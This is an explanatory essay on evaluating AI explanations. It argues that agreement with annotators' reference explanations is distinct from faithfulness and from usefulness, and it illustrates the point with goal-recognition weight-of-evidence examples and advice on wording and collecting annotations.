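# Agreement with annotators and the usefulness of AI explanations

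## What agreement with annotators measures, and what usefulness means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways of telling people why an AI system produced a particular output. To tell good explanations from bad ones, researchers commonly ask people, called annotators, what the right explanation would be. They combine the answers into a reference explanation, which the literature often calls ground truth, and treat it as correct for scoring. An agreement score is any number that expresses how closely the system's explanation matches the reference.

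A high agreement score means that an explanation resembles what the annotators chose. Researchers often hope the explanation will also help people predict what the system will do, notice when it has gone wrong, or use its advice to make better decisions. Agreement scores don't measure these effects, because the annotators' answers contain no data on how the explanation affects the people who receive it.

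### Forms of explanation

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) review 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks in *Teach Me to Explain*. They borrow a description of explaining as a three-part act: someone explains something to someone. In machine learning, the "something" is usually a single output, and the question is why a particular input received its label.

The simplest kind of explanation is a highlight, which marks the parts of the input that support the output. If a system classifies a film review as negative, the highlight might cover the words "extraordinarily horrendous". A highlight could also cover a field on a form or a region of a photograph.

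Other systems select an item from a list. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, worked on goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far. One of their settings is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to storage spots. The system uses the observed moves to predict which spots the player is heading for. Its explanation centres on the move with the highest weight of evidence, a logarithmic measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Similarly, some datasets of school science questions explain an answer with one or two facts from a stock of facts.

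Free text is the least constrained form. One dataset pairs a sentence about a dog running on a track with one about the same dog running around his yard, and labels the pair a contradiction. The annotator's explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence contains that fact, so no highlight could have conveyed it. Large language models now write free text about their own outputs on request, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call the results self-explanations.

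### Agreement, faithfulness and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and much later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Usefulness, which is separate from both, is the measured improvement that an explanation causes in a user's predictions or decisions. Showing that the explanation caused the improvement requires comparing people who receive the explanation with people who do the same task without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call this effect the behavioural value of an explanation.

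An explanation can have one of these properties without another. In an invented case, a bank's model refuses a loan application that lists the applicant's income, length of employment, two missed card payments and address. The address tipped the model towards refusal, but nobody at the bank knows this. Three experienced lenders, acting as annotators, agree that the missed payments best support the refusal. The file then goes to a reviewer, who can uphold or overturn the refusal.

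Suppose the explanation highlights the missed payments. Its agreement score is perfect, but it gives a false account of the model. It also doesn't help the reviewer, who had already read about the missed payments on the form and upholds the refusal, as she would have done without the explanation.

Now suppose the explanation reads "feature 37 = 0.83", where feature 37 is the model's internal code for the default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood. That is accurate. No lender would have chosen it, though, and the reviewer has never heard of feature 37 and decides as before. (The words "the applicant's address" would have been about as faithful, and might have changed her mind.)

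Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. At the loan desk, such a tool would mark an arbitrary field when a refusal is sound and the commas in the address when it is not. The reviewer would soon learn to reopen the files with marked commas, and her decisions would improve. The marks would be useful even though they would match the lenders' choices only by luck and would not show what the model had used.

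Herrewijnen and colleagues would not be content with that kind of help, since they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Calling the imaginary tool useful does not fully contradict them, because the tool helps only while its marks track the model's errors, and the reviewer has no way of noticing when they stop. A user study would correctly record an improvement, but only for the cases and the task in the study. The same marks would not help an applicant who wanted to know what to change before reapplying.

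Measurements on real models also show that faithfulness can change while agreement with annotators does not. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) generated highlights for four versions of one language model, from 22 to 304 million parameters, using LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one input. They measured faithfulness by removing the highlighted words and recording how far the model's confidence fell. On a set of commonsense questions, faithfulness rose from 0.304 for the smallest model to 0.391 for the largest, while overlap with human highlights stayed at 0.23. The pattern was weaker on a second dataset, where the rise in faithfulness was small enough to be chance in a sample of 100. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers doubt that removing words is a fair test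 for every kind of label.

### The annotator, the judge and the user

The loan case has an annotator and a user. Many studies add a judge, who compares finished explanations. Researchers often use one of these people as a proxy for another.

An annotator sees an input and a label and answers the question in the instructions. She usually knows nothing about how the system works, and often she did not choose the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that an annotator who doubts the label she has to justify can offer only a hypothesis or a guess, and they suggest asking her whether she agrees with the label. She wants to complete each item acceptably and move on to the next. In e-SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs like the one about the dog, the average worker wrote 860 explanations.

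The judge looks at the explanations and says which is better, or how good each one is. She wants an explanation that makes sense to her, and nothing happens to her if it is wrong. Her ability to detect flaws depends on her training. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. But even the doctor cannot see inside the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that when a heatmap marks a strange part of an image, a person looking at it cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

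A user has a task to do, and the result will affect her or someone else. She may have information the system lacks, such as how the patient looked this morning. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about scenarios in which an AI system recommended drug doses or placed students in computing courses. They then listed 60 actions the participants would take or want to take, and 12 categories of information those actions relied on. The actions ranged from opening a patient's record to telephoning a pharmacist, and included changes of mind such as trusting the system more. The participants were talking through a mock-up that did not respond to clicks, so the list records intentions. Even so, it covers much more than the question annotators answer, which is what supports the label.

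One person can fill all these roles, as a lender at the bank might, but she would still know and want different things in each. The most common shortcut is to ask people which explanation they find helpful and treat their answers as evidence that it helped. This shortcut failed in a study by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, where participants preferred one style of explanation but caught more of the AI's errors with another.

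### Why evaluators turned to annotators

Annotators' explanations had other uses before researchers began comparing AI explanations against them. By 2007, researchers were collecting highlights to help train text classifiers, and they later used them to train systems that explain themselves. Researchers building MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, collected highlights to check that each question required several sentences to answer.

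DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned this scattered material into a benchmark called *ERASER*, which appeared at a conference in 2020. They put seven datasets with human-marked highlights into one format, collected fuller markings for some of them, and published standard scores. They modeled it on GLUE, a shared set of language tasks that had given researchers common targets and, in their view, driven rapid progress. They hoped *ERASER* would do something similar for explanation research.

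Scoring explanations against annotators' answers usually takes less work than running a user study. For some tasks, asking annotators to mark their reasons adds little to the work of choosing a label. Researchers can then reuse the answers to score a new explanation method in an afternoon, without recruiting anyone, and rank it against other methods by a single number. A user study needs participants and a realistic task, and usually has to be run again for each new method. Annotators' answers also provide a comparison when there are no competing systems. Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, compared their system's explanations with annotators' answers partly because no other explainable goal-recognition system existed, though they also ran a user study.

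Few researchers take that further step. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability and found that only 128, or 0.7%, included any kind of human study. Some of the 18,254 had no explanation to test, so the share among papers that propose a method is probably higher, but even a share several times higher would be low.

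DeYoung and colleagues wrote that agreement with annotators assesses plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on the words it highlighted, and they added separate tests of faithfulness. Neither set of scores involved a user. Later work often defined plausibility by the agreement measure. Heyen and colleagues define it as the overlap between a method's highlights and human ones, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, list overlap scores as the common way of measuring it. But an explanation can convince people without matching what annotators marked, or match and still leave a reader unconvinced, so agreement is only evidence about plausibility.

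Work from 2026 distinguishes the terms more clearly. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats agreement with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility. Sun defines utility as whether an explanation helps a user achieve a goal, and considers giving people a task the stronger way to test it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge work on the inner workings of models by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a similar case for self-explanations. The Orgad and Herrewijnen papers are both position papers, and "actionable" is slightly weaker than "useful", because an explanation may prompt a reviewer to overturn a refusal that she should have upheld.

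### From matching people to helping them

The annotators whose choices an explanation matches and the people it is meant to help are different people doing different things, so we can infer that a matching explanation is helpful only under certain assumptions. The inference is tempting because both groups are called "people".

One assumption is that annotators and users are asking the same question, but they may not be. The annotators justified a label, whereas the reviewer at the bank may want to know why the model did not approve a smaller loan, or whether this refusal is one of its mistakes. The datasets mostly contain justifications of the correct label, so when the model gets the label wrong, which is when the user most needs help, the reference explanation usually supports a different label from the one she sees. The annotation instructions can also change the question. For sentence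 pairs in e-SNLI where the first sentence leaves the second undecided, annotators could highlight words only in the second. An explanation that marks the first sentence therefore loses points because of a rule that users don't know about.

Measuring agreement also assumes that there is a single good answer for the explanation to match. *LiTEx* (2025) tests this on 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with three written explanations of the same label. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as reliance on word meanings or on everyday facts. On 613 items, or 61.2%, the explanations fell into more than one type. Some long explanations had first been split in two, but this added only 102 pieces, too few to account for most of the variety. Highlights can hide such differences. Two annotators marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", one because people do not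 usually wear them together and the other because nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that when several answers are good but a dataset holds only one, a sound explanation will be penalised for being different.

The remaining assumption is that users lack what the explanation supplies. Guo and colleagues formalize this. Let *x* be the input, *ŷ* the system's prediction and *z* an explanation computed from the two, and let *R* be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who draws every possible inference from the information available. Then *R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*), because the ideal decision-maker could already work out everything in *z* from *x* and *ŷ*. Real people do not draw every inference, and an explanation can help them only where they fall short. Guo and colleagues therefore propose estimating, before users see any explanation, how much of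 the attainable improvement people's unaided decisions fail to achieve, which they call the human-complementary value. If a reviewer already gives missed payments their proper weight, highlighting those payments adds nothing.

A high agreement score gives reason to doubt this last assumption, because it means that the explanation is close to what people came up with unaided. If the users resemble the annotators, they could probably have come up with it too. The inference seems stronger when the annotators know more than the users. For one of the ERASER datasets, doctors marked the passages in clinical trial reports that show whether a treatment worked. An explanation that matched their choices could well direct a lay reader to a sentence she would have missed. Another doctor would learn much less from it, except perhaps where to look first in an article of several thousand words.

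## Wording the question: why this, or why not that

Before collecting reference explanations, an evaluator has to write the question annotators will answer. Most instructions ask some version of "why did the system give this output?" Two careful annotators can mark different things and both be right, because each has compared the output with a different alternative. If the instructions don't name the alternative, the agreement score partly measures whether the annotators and the explanation method happened to use the same one.

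### Facts and foils

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys research in philosophy and psychology on everyday explanation. He concludes that people who ask "why P?" want to know why P happened rather than something else, Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil. Speakers usually leave the foil out, but listeners are good at guessing it from wording and tone of voice. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, so the foil is typically what they had expected.

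In Miller's example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" Her action is the same in each case, but a good answer depends on the alternative he has in mind. If he expected her to leave the door closed, "Because she was hot" is a good answer. If he wants to know why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, that answer is poor, since being hot was a reason to do either. A better answer might be that the air conditioning is broken. If he expected Michael to open the door, the answer might be that Elizabeth was sitting nearer to it.

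In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton argues that, roughly, a cause explains why P (the fact) rather than Q (the foil) if it was present in the case of P and nothing corresponding to it was present in the case of Q. For example, if Johnson won a race against Christie and Williams, and Johnson and Williams took steroids but Christie didn't, the steroids explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Lipton rejects the view that it is enough to explain why Johnson won and add that only one runner could win, because any explanation of the victory would then work equally well against every rival. He admits that his account is too simple when several differences separate the fact from the foil, a situation annotators face all the time.

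Some philosophers doubt that every why question has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that a person may simply be curious how something came about, and then wants an unbroken chain of causes. An annotator who reads the instructions as asking for such a chain will mark far more than one who is looking for a difference between the event and a foil.

In annotation, problems start when people have different foils in mind and nobody notices. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that infers people's occupations from short biographies. One biography, labelled "dentist", mentions a medical centre and a specialty in oral and maxillofacial surgery. The medical centre is good evidence if the foil is "accountant", but nearly worthless if the foil is "surgeon", because surgeons work in medical centres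 too. In that case the word "oral" is most of the evidence. If an annotator is thinking of accountants and highlights the medical centre, while the system's explanation contrasts dentists with surgeons and highlights "oral", their highlights do not overlap even though neither is wrong.

### Three questions about one prediction

Goal recognition is convenient for studying wording because the alternatives are explicit, with the system giving every candidate goal a probability. Alshehri and colleagues, whose Sokoban work came up earlier, introduce their method with a simpler puzzle, in which an agent moves one cell at a time through a grid towards one of three goals, *g*₁, *g*₂ or *g*₃. The cells are numbered in rows of nine. The agent starts at cell 19, moves right seven times to cell 26, and then moves up to cell 17.

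The first four moves lie on a shortest route to each of the three goals. At cell 23, the route to *g*₁ turns up, but the agent continues right. The routes to *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the same until cell 26, where the agent turns up towards *g*₂ instead of continuing right towards *g*₃. After this eighth move, the system predicts *g*₂.

An evaluator could ask an annotator three different things about the prediction:

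- Why *g*₂?
- Why not *g*₁?
- What would have happened instead if the goal were *g*₁?

"Why *g*₂?" contains only the fact, so the annotator has to supply the foil, which might be *g*₁, *g*₃ or both. "Why not *g*₁?" contains only the foil, but the annotator can easily fill in the fact when the system has predicted a single goal. The answer to either question is a move the agent made, whereas the answer to the question about what would have happened instead is a move the agent did not make, here up from cell 23 to cell 14.

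That last question usually has a definite answer because it goes from cause to effect. Agents choose moves to suit their goals, so we can suppose a different goal and work out the moves. A similar-sounding question, "what would have been different if the system had predicted *g*₁?", goes from the result back to its causes. Lipton agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that such backward questions tend to be vaguer. Many paths could have led the system to predict *g*₁, and annotators who each imagine one of them have little reason to agree.

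"Why *g*₂?" and "why not *g*₁?" can have the same correct answer. If the annotator takes *g*₁ as the foil, both questions are about what distinguishes *g*₂ from *g*₁, and the answer is the move from 23 to 24. Similarly, the final move upwards correctly answers both "why *g*₂ rather than *g*₃?" and "why not *g*₃?" In general, a move that favours one goal over another counts against the second goal to the same degree.

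But suppose the evaluator meant "why *g*₂ rather than either of the others?", and the annotator again marks the move from 23 to 24 for both questions. Her answer to "why not *g*₁?" is correct, but her answer to "why *g*₂?" is incomplete because that move took the agent towards both *g*₂ and *g*₃. She may have confused the questions or had only *g*₁ in mind, and her marks would be the same in either case. A shared answer is clear evidence of confusion only when the instructions have named the foils and the marked move doesn't distinguish between the goals in one of the questions. For example, any of the first four moves would be a wrong answer to both.

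### The XGR model

Alshehri and colleagues released their paper on eXplainable Goal Recognition (XGR) in 2024, and the journal version followed in 2025. XGR relies on a separate algorithm to recognise goals. In their experiments this was Mirroring, which uses a planner, a program that finds routes. Mirroring first finds the best route to each goal. As the agent moves, Mirroring combines the moves so far with the best way of continuing to each goal. A goal gets more probability when this combined route is nearly as good as the best route to that goal. XGR then uses these probabilities to select which moves to mention in its explanation.

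For a predicted goal *g*, an alternative goal *g′* and a move *o*ᵢ, the model computes

woe(*g*/*g′* : *o*ᵢ | *O*) = log [ P(*g* | *O*ᵢ) / P(*g′* | *O*ᵢ) ]

where "woe" is short for weight of evidence and *O*ᵢ stands for all the moves up to and including *o*ᵢ. A value of 0 means that the two goals are equally likely. A value of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that *g* is twice as likely as *g′*. The move with the highest value answers "why *g*?", and Alshehri and colleagues call it the observational marker. The move with the lowest value answers "why not *g′*?", and they call it the counterfactual observational marker.

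The table gives the paper's values for the grid. The fourth column, which is not in the paper, comes from subtracting each value in the third column from the one below it, starting from the 0 at which the goals were tied.

| Move | Cells | Value for *g*₂ against *g*₁ | Increase since the previous move | Value for *g*₂ against *g*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o*₅ | 23 to 24 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 (tied) |
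| *o*₆ | 24 to 25 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0 (tied) |
| *o*₇ | 25 to 26 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0 (tied) |
| *o*₈ | 26 to 17 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The journal paper numbers these moves inconsistently. In its table, 0.28, 0.51 and 0.69 belong to *o*₄, *o*₅ and *o*₆, but in its worked answers and in the table of the earlier paper, *Explainable Goal Recognition*, they belong to *o*₅, *o*₆ and *o*₇. Counting cells shows which numbering is correct, since an agent that starts at cell 19 and moves right goes from 23 to 24 on its fifth move.

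The highest value is 0.85, so the model's answer to "why *g*₂?" is that the agent moved up from cell 26 to cell 17. For "why not *g*₁?" the lowest value is 0.28, so the answer is that the agent moved right from cell 23 to cell 24. XGR compares a predicted goal only with goals that have fallen behind it, so *g*₃ has only one value, 0.18 on the last move. The answer to "why not *g*₃?" is therefore the same as the answer to "why *g*₂?", and in this case it is correct.

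To show what would have happened instead, the model returns to the position just before the lowest-valued move, uses the planner to find a route to the alternative goal, and reports the first step. For *g*₁, that step is up from 23 to 14, and for *g*₃, it is right from 26 to 27. Alshehri and colleagues point out that the step to 27 is also on a longer route to *g*₂, so taking it would not have ruled out *g*₂.

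### Two readings of "most important"

The model treats 0.85 as the value of the last move, but the number reflects all eight moves. To see why, it helps to go back to the definition of weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, developed the framework that XGR extends, and they explain it with a patient who has a fever. If fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, then learning about the fever doubles the odds of flu, whatever the odds were before. The weight of evidence is log 2. In general,

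log odds afterwards = log odds beforehand + weight of evidence.

Because logarithms add, the total weight of several observations is the sum of their individual weights, as long as we weigh each one given those before it.

In the grid, all three goals are equally likely before the agent moves, so the log odds beforehand are 0. The log odds after any move are then the combined weight of every move so far, and this is what the XGR formula gives. To find the weight of one move we have to subtract the total that had already built up:

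weight of *o*ᵢ alone = log [ P(*g* | *O*ᵢ) / P(*g′* | *O*ᵢ) ] − log [ P(*g* | *O*ᵢ₋₁) / P(*g′* | *O*ᵢ₋₁) ]

An appendix to the XGR paper contains a subtraction of this kind, but Alshehri and colleagues drop the subtracted term by assuming that the goals start out equally likely. All the goals are equally likely before the first move, and *g*₂ and *g*₁ still are just before the fifth. By the sixth, *g*₂ is more likely than *g*₁, so the term is no longer zero.

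The separate weights against *g*₁ are 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. They shrink as the totals grow, so the last move has the highest total and adds the least. (Recomputing the steps from the paper's rounded probabilities changes some of them by a hundredth or two but leaves their order the same.)

"Most important action" can therefore mean either the move at which the total evidence for *g* over *g′* is highest (the cumulative reading) or the move that added the most evidence (the step-by-step reading). If the foil is *g*₁, the cumulative reading gives the last move and the step-by-step reading gives the move from 23 to 24. If the foil is *g*₃, both give the last move, because no earlier move distinguished *g*₂ from *g*₃.

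An annotator would probably find the cumulative reading strange. When an agent heads steadily for its goal, the total tends to rise with every move, so the last move has the highest value. One more step towards *g*₂ would probably have raised the total again and changed the model's answer to "why *g*₂?", even though the agent had done nothing surprising.

Still, the last move is a sensible answer to "why *g*₂?" as long as *g*₃ is a candidate, because it broke the tie between them. That justification depends on the 0.18, but the model selects the move for its 0.85, which compares *g*₂ with a goal that had already been falling behind for three moves.

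If the foil is "any other goal", the step-by-step reading also gives the last move. The published values imply that the probability of *g*₂ after that move is about 0.44. Measured against *g*₁ and *g*₃ together, the last move adds about 0.17, and no other move adds more than about 0.13. If one annotator marks the fifth move and another marks the eighth, they may differ only in their foils or only in their ideas of importance.

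The lowest-value rule for "why not" has a different weakness, in that it can choose a move that added little to the total. In the grid, the rule chooses the move that first took the agent off the route to *g*₁, which was also the largest step. Both are decent reasons to choose that move. But if the totals had been 0.05, 0.90 and 1.00, the rule would still choose the first of those moves, which added 0.05, rather than the next, which added 0.85.

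Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of this problem in a follow-up paper, *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*. They observe that evidence against a goal accumulates as an agent moves away from it, so the lowest total may only mark the latest move. In their example, a car might be going to a park, a petrol station or a supermarket, and it turns away from the park. The total for the park falls to −0.33 at the turn and then to −0.56, −0.67 and −0.76 as the car drives on. They cite the turn, where the total dropped most. But for evidence in favour of a goal, they kept the highest total. The supermarket's totals are 0.22, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.64, so they cite the final move, although the largest rise, 0.25, came one move earlier. Their model applies the step-by-step reading to evidence against a goal and the cumulative reading to evidence for it.

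The system in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) uses a third definition. It scores each observation by how much that observation changed the probability of a goal, giving more weight to recent observations. The calculation involves no particular foil. In the grid it would favour the last move, which raised the probability of *g*₂ by about 0.04, compared with about 0.03 for the fifth. The system then groups observations with similar scores and reports the highest-scoring group for each leading goal, so an explanation may cite one observation or several. An annotator who may mark only one or two moves cannot match an explanation that cites four, however well she understands the situation.

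All these definitions are defensible, and they can lead to different answers about the same path. An annotator who reads only the word "important" cannot know which definition the evaluator will use for scoring.

### How people answer one question or both

Before building XGR, Alshehri and colleagues studied how people explain such predictions in their own words. They recruited 36 people online and showed each of them videos of 18 Sokoban scenarios, six from each of three versions of the game. Every video stopped before the player finished. The participants rated from one to five how likely each goal was and then explained their ratings.

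The researchers divided the participants evenly into three conditions. The "why" group explained why they had rated a goal or goals as the most likely, the "why-not" group explained why they had not given other goals that rating, and the "dual" group answered both questions. This produced 864 explanations, and 828 remained after the researchers removed gibberish, answers of fewer than three words and responses from people whose completion times looked suspicious.

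Alshehri and colleagues then sorted the contrasts in these answers into three types. In an implicit contrast, the person gives reasons for the predicted goal and doesn't mention the alternative. One participant took the player's position on top of a box as a sign that the player was about to push it down to goal 2. In an explicit contrast, the person gives reasons about the alternative. One wrote that the player "would have taken different steps if position 1 was the goal". In an extensive contrast, the person gives both kinds of reasons.

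People who answered both questions kept the answers more separate. Their "why" answers were more often implicit, and their "why not" answers more often explicit, than those of people who answered only one question. People who get a single question seem more likely to put everything relevant into their answer. If so, a reference explanation collected with "why?" alone may contain some of the material that a system would correctly save for "why not?", and the system would score lower for leaving it out of its "why" answer.

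The finding is plausible but weakly supported. Each condition had only twelve people, and the researchers report the shift as a tendency. They also describe the order of the questions inconsistently: according to the method section, people in the dual condition answered "why" first, but according to the discussion of the results, they answered it after "why not". The order matters because a person who has already explained why the player isn't heading for goal 1 has less reason to mention goal 1 again. The participants were also explaining their own predictions, whereas an annotator usually has to explain someone else's prediction and may not agree with it.

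A companion study of expert commentary on StarCraft, a strategy video game, offers similar evidence. The researchers analysed 132 moments when commentators predicted a player's goal. Nobody had asked the commentators a separate "why not" question, and they never cited an observation specifically as evidence against an alternative goal. People watching the Sokoban players did so when asked. Alshehri and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and an expert audience. Those are reasonable explanations, but the data would also be consistent with people rarely volunteering such evidence unless asked.

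### Rewriting an annotation question

When Alshehri and colleagues later collected reference explanations from three annotators, they asked for "the most important action that justifies why the goal is considered the most likely". The annotators could also mark a second most important action, if there was one. For the "why not" version, the researchers asked what justified considering a goal "less likely".

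The annotators could see the predicted goal and the alternatives, so they knew which goal they were explaining. The wording did not specify which alternative to compare it with, whether to compare it with all of them at once, or what made an action important. Because the second action was optional, one annotator could mark a single action while another with the same opinion marked two. "Less likely" could mean less likely than the predicted goal or less likely than before the move.

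An evaluator who wants to fix this should start with the foil, ideally taking it from the people who will use the explanation. Miller points out that the foil a person names shows which part of the system's behaviour she does not understand. The loan reviewer who wonders why the model did not approve a smaller loan has already chosen a foil. If the explanation is meant for her, annotators should compare the refusal with a smaller loan, even if full approval seems to them a more natural comparison.

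Naming each foil in turn becomes impractical when there are many. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis with a hundred thousand alternatives. They suggest ruling out groups in stages, first asking why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is this virus rather than another. Annotators could answer the same sequence of questions.

In the grid there are only two alternatives, so the evaluator can ask about each separately. Suppose that users are likely to expect *g*₁. With the fact, the foil, the number of actions and the meaning of "important" all spelled out, the question might read:

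> The system rates *g*₂ as the most likely goal. Compare *g*₂ with *g*₁ only, and ignore *g*₃. Mark the one move that did the most to make *g*₂ more likely than *g*₁. Judge each move by what it added to the moves before it. If no move made *g*₂ more likely than *g*₁, choose "none".

According to the published numbers, the right answer is the move from 23 to 24. If *g*₃ replaces *g*₁, the right answer is the move from 26 to 17. The evaluator can leave out "why not *g*₁?" because, for this pair of goals, the answer would be the same move, and a conscientious annotator might look for a difference that isn't there.

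The system has to answer the same question as the annotators. When asked "why *g*₂?", XGR as published would give the last move, and it would score badly against this reference explanation even though its probabilities agree perfectly with the annotators' answer. The evaluator can either rank the moves by their separate weights, or keep the published rule and ask annotators to mark the point at which the moves so far, taken together, most strongly favour *g*₂ over *g*₁. In a path like this one, that point is the last move, so annotators are hardly needed to find it.

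The question about what would have happened instead needs its own wording, which should also say how well the imagined agent plans:

> Suppose the agent had been heading for *g*₁ by a shortest route. Mark the first move it would have made differently, and draw the move it would have made instead. If several moves would have been equally good, draw all of them.

Here the annotator should mark the move from 23 to 24 and draw an arrow up from 23 to 14.

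## Collecting annotators' answers and computing the score

After writing the question, an evaluator has to decide who will answer it, what they may see, how many answers to collect for each item, and how to turn those answers into a score. Researchers often report little about these decisions. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) reviewed the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark and found none that documented both the workers' qualifications and the detailed instructions. They then ran experiments to find out how much such details matter.

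### Choosing annotators

Crowd workers are the cheapest choice and the quickest to recruit. Chiang and Lee used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where anyone with an account can do small paid tasks. They picked 100 short film reviews and 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions, all with clear correct answers. For each item, they paid three workers eight US cents each to mark the important words.

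The site shows what share of a worker's past tasks employers have approved, and Chiang and Lee compared workers with different approval rates. On the commonsense questions, about 17% of the answers from workers with rates above 80% had no words marked, although the instructions said that employers would reject such answers. With a threshold of 95%, the figure fell to about 1.7%. But at every threshold, some workers gave careless answers that were harder to spot, marking only the first word or scattered words like "the" and "is". In the end, Chiang and Lee set ten trial tasks and hand-picked the workers who took a reasonable time and kept giving valid answers. Hand-picking risks favouring workers who think like the evaluator, but Chiang and Lee say they tried not to select for any particular pattern of marking.

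Trained staff cost more and are easier to instruct, but they don't necessarily agree. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) employed ten full-time annotators to mark the sentences that answer yes-or-no questions. After two pilot rounds, the annotators still often chose different sentences. Experts cost the most, so evaluators are tempted to hire only one per item. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues had one doctor mark each clinical trial report. They expected doctors to agree with one another, but couldn't check this without a second set of marks.

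The same model's score can also change with the annotators' backgrounds. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) collected highlights from six groups of annotators, defined by age and ethnicity, and compared them with highlights from 16 language models. The models generally agreed best with older and white annotators. If the explanations are for a known group of users, it makes sense to recruit annotators who resemble them.

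### Writing the instructions

Besides naming the foil, the instructions have to specify how much to mark. Chiang and Lee gave their hand-picked workers seven instructions for the same items. Four were vague, asking for the "words" or the "parts" that "support" the correct label or are "critical for predicting" it. Two combined a vague instruction with four worked examples, which marked either as few words as possible or whole phrases. The last defined a word as important if removing it would lower the worker's confidence in the label.

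On the film reviews, workers marked 21% of the words under the removal instruction and 45% after seeing the examples with whole phrases. The percentages for the other instructions fell in between. Workers also agreed with one another most on the reviews under the removal instruction. Worked examples changed how much workers marked but did not make them agree more, which surprised Chiang and Lee.

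These results support using a precise definition, and Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues later reused the removal wording for their own commonsense questions. That wording causes problems when a text contains several reasons for the same label, as discussed at the end of this section.

Free-text explanations need different guidance, because a worker asked to explain a label can just restate the sentence. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that annotators for LiveNLI, a set of sentence pairs with several explanations each, had to add new information, refer to specific parts of the sentences and avoid merely repeating them.

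### Deciding what annotators see

Annotators might see the system's prediction, its explanation, both or neither.

Showing annotators the prediction ensures that they all explain the same output, and a question such as "why did the system predict *g*₂?" makes no sense without it. But annotators may then have to defend a label they doubt, so Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let them choose their own, which means that some annotators explain different labels. Brandl and Eberle (2024) reused the highlights from that study in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, but kept only those from annotators who had chosen the correct label. An evaluator can get most of both benefits by asking for the annotator's own label first, then showing the prediction.

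One reason to show annotators the system's explanation is that checking a suggestion should be quicker than starting from nothing. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators, though with labels rather than explanations. The annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccines, and some saw themes that a language model had suggested. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but did make them agree with the model more. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against a reference from unassisted annotators (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and its formula is given below). The same labels scored 0.79 against a reference from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

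Other researchers have reported that a model's hints are harmless, but agreement between annotators can't establish this. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful images and text, that agreement was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without them. These scores don't measure how close annotators were to the model, and people can move towards its answers on some items without agreeing with each other more than before.

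It is safer to collect independent answers first and show explanations in a separate, later round. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset, VariErrNLI, whose four annotators worked this way. They first wrote their own explanations and then judged everyone's.

### Collecting several answers per item

The *LiTEx* results showed that careful people often give different answers, even when explaining the same label, so one answer per item is not enough. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* among annotators who had chosen the label themselves. When four annotators agreed on the label of a sentence pair, two of their explanations used the same *LiTEx* type of reasoning 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other.

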